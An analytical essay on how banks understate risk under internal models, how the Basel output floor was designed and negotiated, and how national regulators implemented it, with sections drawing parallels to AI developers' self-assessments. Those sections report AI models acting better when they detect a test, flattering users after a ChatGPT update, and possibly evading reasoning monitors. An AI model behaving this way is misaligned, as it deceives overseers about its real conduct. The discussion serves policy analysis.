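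Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large US, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter (days when trading losses exceeded the bank's own value-at-risk estimate), close to what accurate models would produce. The average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so the banks overstated their trading risk in calmer years. From 2007 to 2009 it was 1.52, almost two and a half times the expected number.

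A financial crisis also surprises honest banks, so differences between banks are stronger evidence. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the sample average. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year keeps the lowest capital multiplier, 3. The multiplier rises from the fifth exception, reaching 4 at the tenth, and the bank faces closer scrutiny. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below. Poor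 models could explain some of that gap, since they would keep producing exceptions, but model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth exception and the fifth.

A bank can understate its trading risk by adjusting its risk estimates less in response to recent market swings. Begley and colleagues found that past volatility had a weaker effect on reported value-at-risk (VaR) when a bank had little equity. Sizova, using a larger dataset, also found evidence that banks underreport trading risk.

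In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) looked at whole banks instead of single estimates. They studied 115 banks in 21 countries that received approval for internal models between 2007 and 2010. After approval, a bank's risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points from an average of 51.5% of total assets. For the average bank, that was enough to raise the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

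Because the Basel Committee intended some capital relief, Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to separate manipulation from a shift to safer loans, better measurement and honest modelling errors as causes of the fall in reported risk. The fall was concentrated at banks with little capital, as theoretical models of misreporting predict. It was smaller where external audit rules were stricter and larger where a supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models. Honest modelling errors should not depend much on how many banks a supervisor oversees.

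They also examined banks that later failed or needed a rescue. Before the failure or rescue, reported risk rose at banks without internal models, as one would expect of a bank in trouble, but fell at banks that had internal models and little capital.

The case is weakest on the shift to safer loans. Only 148 yearly observations included loan types, and in that sample the average fall was no longer statistically significant after controlling for differences between years. It remained significant for banks with little capital. The German loan data are stronger evidence, because balance sheets also cannot show whether any particular estimate was wrong.

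### What the ECB found when it inspected the models

The data used by Behn and colleagues end in 2012, and those used by Plosser and Santos and by Begley and colleagues end in 2013. Supervisors have since examined internal models much more closely. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (TRIM, 2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them severe. Estimates of loss given default were the weakest area. Among the investigations of models for households and small companies, 95% of those that covered loss given default found at least one severe problem with its estimates, compared with 67% for probability of default.

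Many of the errors came from choices that an outsider would hardly notice. In one of the ECB's illustrations, a bank's borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers, which gives 2.7% in this example because the recent years, with more borrowers and lower default rates, count for more. In another illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% if the calculation starts in 2013, after the bad years. Some banks also counted customers who had no loan or credit line and were therefore less likely to default.

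The ECB let the banks keep using their models but restricted many of the models until the banks had corrected them. These restrictions and the model changes approved during the review raised the RWA covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' ratios of highest-quality capital to RWA fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. The ECB (2021) said that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

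That is strong evidence of understatement but weaker evidence of a motive. The inspectors were looking for requirements that were too low, so their restrictions would mostly have raised risk-weighted assets (RWA) even if the banks' errors had been random. The ECB also attributes some deficiencies to unclear rules and differing national interpretations. For trading risk, the ECB used a common method to reset the value-at-risk (VaR) multipliers of 30 banks, raising about half of them and lowering eight.

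The 12% is far below the 76% that Behn and colleagues calculated. Their figure covers only the unsecured part of German company loans and is based on defaults in a period that included a recession. The ECB, by contrast, imposes its restrictions in response to specific breaches of the rules, so a bank that makes permissible choices in its own favour could pass an inspection even if its estimate is still too low.

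The ECB says that TRIM reduced differences in banks' capital requirements that did not reflect differences in risk. Its main numerical evidence is a simulation in which the spread between banks' average loss given default narrowed considerably after the restrictions, especially for unsecured loans. Part of that narrowing was automatic, because the simulation assumed an average of 45% for unsecured loans at banks where the ECB had imposed a minimum. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, the effect of its binding orders on capital could not be estimated in advance, because it depended on how each bank chose to comply.

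### What is known about AI developers

The methods behind the bank studies are hard to apply to AI. Several banks often lend to the same company, so researchers can compare their estimates of its risk, but AI developers mainly rate their own models. Behn and colleagues could check banks' estimated probabilities of default against thousands of actual defaults. The disasters that AI safeguards are meant to prevent are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a rating was right. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, too few to test statistically whether those with more to gain report less risk. The evidence on AI developers is therefore limited to a small number of individual cases.

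In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, says that the company's tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Later events contradicted the company's assessment, and the error was in its commercial favour. But OpenAI had misjudged everyday behaviour, not formally rated a catastrophic risk, and one case cannot show whether the error came from bias or chance.

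A month later, Anthropic, another leading developer, announced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An understated rating would have spared the company the cost of the safeguards, so the decision is evidence that the bias does not affect every assessment, though it does not show that the company's other ratings were accurate.

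There is better evidence for a source of error that banks do not have, which is that an AI model may behave better when it detects a test. A borrower does not become safer because a bank is calculating its probability of default. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they were more aware of being tested. A developer that tests such a model can follow its procedures honestly and still understate the risk.

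Test awareness could also distort comparisons between an old model and a new one. If the new model scores the same as the old one but recognises more of the tests, it could still behave worse in ordinary use. Monitors that read the model's reasoning might reveal the difference, unless the new model is also better at evading them.

Such errors would tend to understate risk even if no developer wanted a low rating. Comparing developers' results might not reveal them, because models from different companies could all behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

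## How a floor changes what firms report and what risks they take

The output floor limits how far a bank's own risk estimates can lower its capital requirement. A bank chooses its estimates and its loans with the rules in mind, so a floor can change both. It encourages honest reporting by reducing what a bank gains from a false report. It also reduces the reward for lending safely, because a bank under a binding floor faces the same requirement whether its low estimates are true or false.

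### When a minimum makes honest reporting pay

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, modelled how a floor affects what banks report. The supervisor in the model can't tell safe banks from risky ones, so it bases each bank's capital requirement on the risk the bank reports. A risky bank can therefore hold less capital by claiming to be safe. The supervisor catches only some of the banks that lie, or can impose only limited penalties on them. Blum showed that risky banks may then report honestly only if the supervisor adds a minimum capital requirement that doesn't depend on reported risk, such as a leverage ratio.

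A simplified version with invented figures shows why. For every €100 of loans, a safe bank must hold €2 of capital and a risky bank €8. Each euro of capital costs a risky bank's shareholders 10 cents a year more than a euro of deposits. Half of that is the higher return investors demand on capital, and the other half comes from limited liability. If the bank has a 5% chance each year of losing more than €8, shareholders expect to lose 5 cents a year on each euro of capital. If the bank had borrowed that euro from insured depositors instead, the deposit insurer would bear the loss.

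A risky bank that claims to be safe holds €2 of capital instead of €8 and saves 60 cents a year. Suppose the supervisor catches one false report in ten and can take at most all of the bank's capital. The expected fine is then 10% of €2, or 20 cents, so lying pays. If every bank must hold at least €4, the lie saves only 40 cents, and the expected fine rises to 40 cents because the bank has more to lose. With any higher minimum, the bank does better by reporting honestly. Blum identified both effects. The minimum makes limited liability worth less to the bank beforehand, and it leaves the supervisor more to take afterwards.

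If the supervisor catches a share q of false reports and a euro of capital costs c more than a euro of deposits, honest reporting pays when the minimum L satisfies

L ≥ 8c ÷ (q + c)

With c at 10 cents, the minimum depends on the quality of supervision as follows.

| Share of false reports caught | Minimum capital that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | €5.33 |
| 10% | €4.00 |
| 20% | €2.67 |
| 30% | €2.00 |

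At 30%, the ordinary requirement for safe banks is enough. If the supervisor never caught anyone, only a minimum of €8 would work, and reports would no longer matter. Berardi and Marcelletti's *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* (2017) describes the same relationship in Blum's model, where a weaker supervisor needs a higher leverage ratio.

A minimum just above €4 raises the risky bank's capital from €2 to €8, because the bank stops lying about its risk. A floor can therefore raise a firm's capital above the floor itself if the firm had been deliberately understating its risk. The drawback is that the safe bank must hold twice as much capital as its risk requires.

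The result rests on several assumptions:

- The supervisor can't observe a bank's risk. If it could, it would set the right requirement without asking for a report.
- Capital costs shareholders more than deposits do. Otherwise a false report would save nothing.
- Detection and punishment are both limited in the example. A supervisor that caught every liar could deter lying with a modest fine. One that caught a tenth of them could do it with a fine of €6, but a bank with €2 of capital can't pay €6.
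- Banks are either safe or risky and can't change. The model therefore leaves out any effect of the minimum on which loans a bank makes.

There is some evidence that punishment is too weak in practice. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, used hand-collected data on changes to banks' risk models and found that penalties gave banks little incentive to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting. Wu and Zhao, in *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power*, conclude that, in the long run, regulators should add a leverage ratio to risk-weighted requirements. Berardi and Marcelletti instead favour risk-weighted requirements backed by fines. But they impose truthful reporting as a condition of their model, so their result can't show that fines would produce it.

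Blum's minimum is a leverage ratio, but an output floor works in much the same way when the standardised approach gives safe and risky borrowers the same risk weight, as it does for most unrated companies. A risky bank can't lower that weight by reporting less risk.

### Banks that choose among many risk models

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, replaced Blum's two kinds of bank with a range. Each bank knows which risk model is correct for its loans but can report a more optimistic one. The further the reported model is from the truth, the more it harms the bank, which must persuade the supervisor and may make worse decisions itself. But a more optimistic model also lets the bank lend more by lowering its capital requirement. A bank with €8 of capital can lend €100 under an 8% requirement and €200 under a 4% requirement.

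In this model, well-designed fines can produce honest reports without a floor. The supervisor fines a bank when its losses were very unlikely according to the risk model it reported. Fines fail when the competing risk models agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters. Only a disaster can then expose the optimistic model, and by then the bank that used it has no capital left to pay a fine. The supervisor could instead promise to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk, but rescues may weaken market discipline. It could also set requirements so high that even the banks reporting the least risk would survive long enough to pay.

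Colliard finds that if fines are not available, requirements should depend less on reported risk across the whole range. Suppose the true risks of three banks call for capital of 2%, 5% and 8%. A flatter rule might require 3.5%, 5% and 6.5%. A bank that understated its risk by one step would then save 1.5 percentage points of capital instead of three, though the riskiest bank would hold too little. A floor of 3.5% would raise only the safest bank's requirement, so the riskiest bank could still save three points by reporting the middle bank's risk. Colliard attributes Blum's case for a leverage ratio to the simplifying assumption that there are only two kinds of bank, because a flatter rule and a floor are then equivalent.

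In Colliard's model, a floor reduces misreporting when there is only one bank, because estimates below the level that triggers the floor save no more capital. With many banks, a floor can make some riskier banks misreport more. It raises the safest banks' capital requirements, so they have to lend less and interest rates rise. Lending then becomes more profitable for riskier banks whose requirements are above the floor, but they can lend more only by reporting less risk.

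This side effect depends on banks being unable to raise new capital cheaply. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, see no evidence that capital requirements have constrained lending by euro area banks. If they are right, the rise in interest rates and the extra misreporting should both be small. Even then, a floor that suits honest modelling errors can backfire when banks choose their models strategically, as Colliard warns.

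In the version published in 2019, Colliard lets the supervisor audit risk models. The supervisor again makes requirements less sensitive to reported risk, this time to save on audits. When a false report lowers the capital requirement by less, fewer audits are enough to deter it.

### When the riskier loan becomes relatively cheaper

Real banks, unlike those in Blum's model, can become safer or riskier by changing their loans. Under a binding floor, each loan counts at 72.5% of its standardised weight, and the internal weight no longer affects the calculation. The table compares two €100 loans.

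| | Safe loan | Riskier loan | Riskier ÷ safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal weight | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Standardised weight | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |
| Weight under a binding floor | 29% | 47.1% | 1.6 |
| Capital at 8% of the internal weight | €0.80 | €4.80 | 6.0 |
| Capital at 8% of the floored weight | €2.32 | €3.77 | 1.6 |

Replacing the safe loan with the riskier one requires €4.00 of extra capital under the bank's own model, but only €1.45 under the floor. The riskier borrower pays more interest, so a swap that was unprofitable without the floor may become profitable.

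Suppose the bank finds a safer borrower for the safe loan, so that the loan's true weight falls from 10% to 5%. The capital cost stays at €2.32, as it would if the bank had only changed its estimate. Under the floor, greater safety reduces the capital cost only if it affects the regulator's categories, such as a company's rating. For mortgages, as Arnal and Lannoo explain, the standardised weight can depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. A bank can therefore still save capital by asking home buyers for larger deposits, but not by choosing the buyers least likely to lose their jobs from among those with equal deposits.

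The incentive to take more risk lasts only while the floor binds. If a bank made only these two kinds of loan, the floor would stop binding once riskier loans reached about 60% of its lending. After that, each further swap would again require €4.00 of capital. A bank that starts with only safe loans can therefore shift much of its lending to riskier loans before the incentive ends.

A binding floor can also favour the safer loan, depending on the gap between the internal and standardised weights. *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor* (Acosta-Smith, Bassanin and Sabuga, 2026) shows this with another pair of assets. One has an internal weight of 35% and a standardised weight of 65%, and the other has an internal weight of 32% and a standardised weight of 38%. The floor raises the first asset's weight to 47.1% and lowers the second's to 27.6%, so the bank gains by moving towards the second,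 which its own model rates as slightly safer.

For British banks, the gap does favour the riskier loans. Acosta-Smith and colleagues use an average internal weight of 16% and a standardised weight of 30% for mortgages, compared with 57% and 70% for loans to companies. A binding floor raises the mortgage weight to about 22% and lowers the company weight to about 51%. In their simulated economic expansion, the floor slows mortgage lending and speeds up lending to companies, with only a small effect on total credit. Since nobody defaults in the model, it can't show whether this shift would cause more banks to fail.

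### Whether banks take more risk

The output floor is too recent to have produced much evidence, so most of the evidence comes from the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio is a more extreme case because it would require the same capital for both loans in the table, so a bank could swap one for the other without needing more capital.

*Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011) models a market in which some banks specialise in low-risk loans and others in high-risk loans. A 3% leverage ratio requirement makes specialising in low-risk loans unprofitable, because banks must hold more capital than those loans would otherwise need. The low-risk banks respond by adding high-risk loans until they have used all the extra capital. If low-risk loans needed 1% capital and high-risk loans 8%, a bank could put about 29% of its lending into high-risk loans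 before it needed more than 3% capital overall.

In the model, loans mostly move from one bank to another, so total lending of each kind hardly changes, but the banks become more alike. More banks hold low-risk loans, so more of them lose money if those loans turn out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. A moderate shock does less damage because the losses are spread out, but a severe one can bring down more banks. Kiema and Jokivuolle consider a shock of that size plausible given the American subprime mortgage crisis. With a much higher leverage ratio, the extra capital outweighs this danger and the banking system becomes more stable. In the published version, *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?* (2014), low-risk banks also move into high-risk loans until the leverage ratio no longer binds.

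Grill, Lang and Smith (2016), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, looked for the same behaviour in data on EU banks from 2005 to 2014. They compared banks below the proposed 3% minimum leverage ratio with banks above it, before and after the Basel Committee announced its plan for a leverage ratio at the end of 2009. They estimate that the new rule raised the ratio of risk-weighted assets (RWA) to total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points at the banks below the minimum.

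That increase was small compared with the extra capital, and the estimated probability that these banks would get into distress fell significantly. Grill and colleagues give two reasons why the shift to riskier assets is limited. A bank that takes on too much risk becomes subject to the risk-based requirement again, and shareholders with more of their own money at stake are more careful. The final version of the study, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2024), *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, still concludes that the benefits should outweigh the added risk.

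The study assumes that banks report their risk truthfully, but more honest reporting could also explain some of the rise. Banks below the minimum could no longer save capital by understating their RWA, so they had less reason to do it. If some banks understated it less, their reported risk would rise without any change in their loans. The estimate may therefore overstate how much extra risk banks took.

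The reassuring result may not carry over fully to the output floor. A bank can meet a leverage ratio only by holding more capital or fewer assets, but it can also meet a binding output floor by moving to assets with lower standardised weights. If the regulator has set some of those weights too low, the bank can lower its requirement while taking more risk. But the output floor still requires somewhat more capital for risky loans than for safe ones, so it does less than a leverage ratio to weaken the incentive to lend safely.

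### Whether better models still pay

A binding floor also limits how much a bank gains from a better model. In the Basel Committee's example, approved models still reduce the bank's RWA from 140 to 101.5 after the floor, but a more accurate model that lowered the modelled total of 76 would not reduce RWA any further.

The bank could replace its market risk model with the standardised approach without raising its final RWA. The market risk part would rise from 2 to 4 and the modelled total from 76 to 78, which is still well below the floor of 101.5. Giving up the model for asset class B instead would raise the modelled total to 103, and the final RWA by only 1.5. Giving up the model for asset class A would raise the final RWA by 9.5. A bank in this position has good reason to keep its most valuable model and stop paying for the others.

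Risk.net's *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* reported that reforms to the Basel rules for market risk (FRTB) were forcing large lenders to consider abandoning their own models. That would weaken the push towards better risk management that the Basel Committee wanted from internal models. A bank could still use its model to set interest rates, but the model would no longer need the supervisor's approval.

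Some of the models banks give up may not be worth keeping. The ECB encourages banks to switch to the standardised approach when a model covers a small portfolio, has little representative data or costs a lot to maintain. A fall in the number of models would therefore not prove that the floor had made banks worse at measuring risk. A more worrying sign would be banks no longer improving the models for their largest portfolios, where better estimates affect the most lending.

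### Safety work and favourable assessments at an AI developer

Colliard suggests that the same analysis fits other cases in which someone's own model helps determine how others treat them, such as stress tests or a trader's pay. An AI developer whose own tests can lighten its duties is in a similar position. It can get a good result by making the model safer, for instance by removing dangerous biology from the training data, or by choosing tests that the model is likely to pass.

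In the hypothetical law described earlier, suppose outside tests cost the developer €3 million a year, protection against theft €10 million and monitoring of users €2 million, while incident reports cost almost nothing. If the floor consists of monitoring and incident reports, a good assessment saves the developer €13 million. Suppose it costs €6 million to earn that assessment by making the model safe enough, or €1 million, including the expected penalty, to get it by choosing gentle tests. The developer would then gain €7 million by making the model safe enough and €12 million by choosing gentle tests.

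If the regulator adds protection against theft to the floor, a good assessment saves the developer only €3 million. That no longer covers the cost of the safety work, but it still covers the cost of the gentle tests. The higher floor limits the harm from a false assessment, since even a developer that cheats must protect its model from theft. But it also removes the reward for real safety before the reward for misleading tests, because the tests are cheaper.

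Better checking can reverse that order. If inspections and penalties raised the expected cost of gentle tests to €8 million, the developer would choose the safety work under the lower floor, but neither the safety work nor gentle tests under the higher one. As in Blum's model, a regulator that catches more false reports can set a lower floor, which preserves more of the reward for real safety. The developer may also want a safer model for other reasons, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits, just as a bank wants its loans repaid.

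Penalties after the event are likely to work badly for the most serious risks. In Colliard's model, they fail when only a disaster can reveal which estimate was wrong. An AI developer whose system helped cause a catastrophe might be able to pay for only a small part of the damage. The regulator would have to look for misleading assessments before a disaster, for example by repeating the tests or examining how the developer chose them. Penalties also can't prevent honest mistakes, such as those caused by a system that behaves better when it detects a test, but a floor still gives some protection against them.

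Developers could also shift towards riskier products, as banks may do. If a model with dangerous abilities and one without them need almost the same safeguards, the developer has less reason to release the milder one. Grill and colleagues found that extra capital more than made up for the additional risk at banks. That may not hold for AI safeguards, because capital can absorb a loss from any source, while safeguards are more specific. For example, monitoring users for attempts to make biological weapons does not stop someone from using the model to break into a power company's computers.

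A high floor could also weaken developers' incentive to improve their tests, as it can weaken banks' incentive to improve their risk models. If a bank stops using its own model, its supervisor can use the standardised risk weights instead. AI regulators have no equivalent, so if developers tested less, regulators would know less about which AI models were dangerous.

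## How 72.5% was chosen and what governments did with it

A high floor has drawbacks as well as benefits, and the Basel Committee's members took three years to agree on a level. They settled on 72.5%, halfway between two negotiating positions. Since then, the European Union has added exceptions, Britain and Canada have delayed the floor, and US regulators have proposed to do without it.

### From consultation to compromise

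The Committee proposed the new floor in December 2014, in a consultation paper called *Capital floors*. It asked how to design the floor but left the level open, because it was still rewriting the standardised approaches. The floor would be a percentage of the figures those approaches produced, so nobody could yet judge whether 70% or 80% was strict.

In March 2016, another consultation paper, *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets*, mentioned a floor of between 60% and 90%. The table applies that range to the bank in the Committee's worked example, which has risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 76 with its models and 140 without them. The last column shows how much of the capital reduction from its models the bank would keep.

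| Floor level | RWA | Minimum capital | Share of the reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 76 | 6.08 | 100% |
| 60% | 84 | 6.72 | 88% |
| 70% | 98 | 7.84 | 66% |
| 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 | 60% |
| 75% | 105 | 8.40 | 55% |
| 90% | 126 | 10.08 | 22% |

The floor would therefore have slightly reduced the benefit of using models at one end of the range and removed most of it at the other.

The United States wanted a high floor, while several European countries wanted a low one or none, largely because their banks own different assets. American banks sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies. European banks tend to keep theirs, and their models give these loans very low risk weights. Many European companies also have no credit rating, so the standardised approach gives them a risk weight of 100% however sound they are. A floor based on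 that approach was bound to raise capital requirements more for European banks. It would add little to the requirements of the largest American banks, because US law already held them to a stricter floor.

A Committee meeting in Santiago in November 2016 ended without a deal, and in January 2017 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee postponed the meeting they had planned to approve the reforms. During 2017 the dispute narrowed to a few percentage points, with the United States asking for 75% and France and Germany for 70%. In December they agreed on 72.5%.

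### What the impact studies could settle

In January 2016 the governors had told the Committee to finish the reforms without significantly increasing overall capital requirements. To check whether a draft met this condition, the Committee asked banks to calculate their requirements under it. The final study, based on figures from the end of 2015, found little change on average for large international banks. The European Banking Authority's parallel study found that Tier 1 requirements at European banks would rise by about 13%.

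These studies limited the bargaining by showing that a very high floor would break the governors' instruction. They also gave each country a rough estimate of what its own banks would pay, which probably made countries less willing to compromise.

The Committee's impact studies measured costs, but the right level for the floor also depends on how often models are wrong. To find the level at which a floor does more good than harm, the Committee would have needed to know how far banks' estimates fall below the truth, and how often a low estimate is correct and the standardised weight is too high. Behn and colleagues' German data give some idea of how far estimates fall short for loans to companies. The impact studies estimated neither quantity, and they give no reason to choose 72.5% over 70% or 75%.

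The last step was therefore a bargain over a fairly small amount. For the bank in the example, moving the floor from 72.5% to 70% or 75% changes the minimum capital by 0.28, or about 3%. Having a floor at all added 2.04, and analysis and the governors' instruction did more than the final negotiation to settle that larger amount.

### The phase-in

Under the compromise, the floor was to start at 50% in 2022 and rise gradually to 72.5% in 2027. In March 2020 the governors delayed every step by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. The European Union and Britain then set later dates.

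| Floor level | Basel, 2017 plan | Basel, after the 2020 delay | European Union | Britain | RWA of the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | – | 76 |
| 55% | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | – | 77 |
| 60% | 2024 | 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 84 |
| 65% | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | 91 |
| 70% | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2029 | 98 |
| 72.5% | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 | 101.5 |

The first step does not affect this bank, because its models reduce RWA only to 54% of the standardised figure. A bank whose models produced 71% would not be affected until the final year. The early steps therefore affect only the banks with the lowest estimates relative to the standardised approach, which also have the most adjusting to do.

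If a supervisor caps the increase in RWA at 25% during the phase-in, the example bank benefits only in the year the floor is 70%, when the cap lowers its RWA from 98 to 95. The cap ends when the floor reaches 72.5%, and the bank's RWA would then jump from 95 to 101.5. That rise of 6.5 is larger than the 3.5 that the step from 70% to 72.5% would cause without the cap.

A phase-in gives banks time to raise capital from profits instead of cutting their lending. It also gives banks and their governments several years to reopen the decision.

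### The European Union's exceptions

The EU put the floor into law in 2024 and kept the 72.5%. It made its concessions in how banks calculate the standardised total, S, where few people outside banking would notice them. Until the end of 2032, banks can use lower risk weights for certain loans when they calculate the floor.

The most important exception covers companies without a credit rating. When calculating the floor, a bank may give them a weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates their probability of default (PD) at 0.5% or less.

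The €10 million loan to the manufacturer, with a PD of 0.5%, just qualifies for the exception. If the floor applied to this loan alone, the exception would lower the minimum capital under the full floor from €580,000 to €377,000. The bank's own model gives a requirement of €495,040, so the floor would raise the bank's requirement only without the exception.

The saving may well be justified, since many unrated companies are safe, and the European negotiators' objection to the flat 100% was one of their better ones. But the test for who qualifies relies on the bank's own estimate, which the Committee had otherwise kept out of S. A bank that is bound by the floor and estimates the manufacturer's PD at 0.6% could reduce its floor on the loan by €203,000, or 35%, by revising the estimate to 0.5%. Without the exception, the same revision would leave the floor unchanged.

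An AI rule could go wrong in the same way. If the hypothetical law described earlier set a floor requiring every developer to monitor its users, but excused developers whose own tests showed very little risk, the floor would depend on the assessment it was supposed to limit.

A second exception covers home loans. Member states may let banks use a weight of 10% instead of 20% for the part of a mortgage up to 55% of the home's value, and 45% instead of 75% for the part between 55% and 80%. For a mortgage of €160,000 on a home worth €200,000, the average weight falls from about 37% to 21%. Banks qualify only if their past losses on such loans have been very low. This condition is better than the one for companies because a bank can revise a forecast more easily than its past losses. However, a long housing boom can make any lender's record look good.

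Both exceptions are temporary, so banks will have reason to press for extensions as 2032 approaches. The argument about the floor already resumed in 2026, while the European Commission was planning further reforms of its bank rules. France's supervisor called for changes to the floor, and the Finnish and Dutch supervisors opposed them. The ECB prefers to apply the floor only at the top of a banking group, and CEPS proposes removing overlaps with supervisors' add-ons. Each of these changes would address some of the banks' complaints without lowering the 72.5%.

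### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's banks, first planned to start in January 2025. After three postponements, the start date is now 1 January 2027. The PRA kept 2030 as the year for the full 72.5%, so British banks begin at 60% and have three years to adjust.

The PRA also treated unrated companies differently. A bank may use a weight of 65% for those it judges to be investment grade, meaning very likely to meet their debts, but it must then use 135% for the others. If its unrated lending is divided equally between the two groups, the average is still 100%, so the British version avoids a general reduction for every bank that uses it. It favours banks with safer customers over those with riskier ones, as it should. The bank's own judgement still matters, and being optimistic saves it even more than in the EU, because moving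 a company between the groups changes its weight by 70 percentage points.

Canada moved first but stopped at 67.5%. OSFI set the floor at 65% in 2023, raised it to 67.5% in 2024 and planned to reach 72.5% in 2026. In July 2024 it postponed the next increase by a year to take account of other countries' timetables. In February 2025 it suspended increases until further notice and promised banks at least two years' warning before resuming them.

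The pause matters because modelled RWA at Canada's six largest banks are between 65% and 70% of the standardised total. Under the simple formula, a floor of 67.5% would bind only the banks in the lower half of that range. It would not bind Toronto-Dominion, which is at about 70%.

### The American floor before 2026

The United States has had its own floor since 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. The law's Collins Amendment forbids regulators to set any bank's minimum capital requirements below those that apply to banks generally, or below the general requirements that were in force in 2010. It replaced the temporary Basel II floors in the United States with a permanent one.

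*Capital Recalibration*, a guide by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, explains that the largest banks calculate their capital under the US standardised approach and again under the "advanced approaches", which use their internal models. The more binding result applies, which means f is 100% in the Basel formula.

The US standardised approach has no separate charge for operational risk. If it otherwise gave the same figures as the Basel version, the bank in the Committee's example would have a floor of 128, compared with 101.5 under the Basel rule. The bank's models could raise its requirement but not lower it below the standardised figure.

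A bank in this position keeps its models mainly because the rules require it to, and one would expect little benefit from models whose favourable results never count. In a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) judged that the advanced approaches had indeed added complexity and burden "without commensurate benefits".

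US regulators tried twice to adopt the 2017 Basel reforms, but neither proposal became law. The 2023 proposal would have raised requirements for highest-quality capital by an estimated 16% at the affected banking groups, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% at the global groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### The March 2026 proposal

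On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators published a third version. Aiken and colleagues explain that the largest, most internationally active banks would make one calculation instead of two. It would use standardised methods for credit risk, shareholdings and operational risk, with more detailed risk weights than the current US approach. For example, a mortgage's weight would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Other banks could also choose the new method.

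Banks would keep internal models only for market risk. One reason, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, is that frequent data allow banks to calibrate these models well. But findings by Begley and colleagues suggest that frequent data are not enough to make banks estimate their trading risk honestly.

The proposal contains no output floor. Requirements for credit risk would still be higher than under the Basel standard, because banks without models must meet the standardised figure in full. With the same weights as in the Committee's example, the bank would have RWA of 138 (124 for credit risk, 12 for operational risk and 2 for market risk), compared with the 101.5 required by the Basel floor.

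An aggregate floor would also do little to limit market risk models once everything else is standardised. The other risks would already count at their full standardised amount, so the floor could bind only if market risk made up more than 27.5% of the standardised total, and at most banks it is far less. Even at a trading firm where it made up 40%, the models would have to cut measured market risk by more than 69% before the floor applied. Regulators would need a separate floor on market risk to limit trading models.

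They proposed nearly the opposite, that a bank with an approved model would use its model's result for market risk, but never more than the standardised figure. The OCC, which regulates national banks, calls the standardised method a "credible fallback approach" in *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026), so the method would also apply where a bank has no acceptable model. The table compares these uses of the standardised figure for a bank whose standardised market risk is 4.

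| Model's result | Standardised method as fallback only | Separate floor at 72.5% | Standardised result as a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A cap reduces high estimates but leaves low ones unchanged, so requirements are too low on average even if every bank is honest. Suppose that the true figure is 4, the cap is also 4, and a bank's model gives 3 half the time and 5 the other half. The model is right on average, but the bank's average requirement is 3.5. With a 72.5% floor instead of the cap, the average would be 4.

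The case for the cap is that it encourages banks to keep their internal models. The Basel rules add extra capital where a model lacks good price data, which can push the modelled figure above the standardised one. Some banks would then give up their models, and Risk.net reported that large lenders were considering this. Aiken and colleagues say that one of the proposal's aims is to encourage the use of robust internal models, and a bank is more likely to keep a model that can only lower its capital requirement. A regulator could pursue that aim and still add a floor, so that a bank's requirement for market risk always lay between 72.5% and 100% of the standardised figure.

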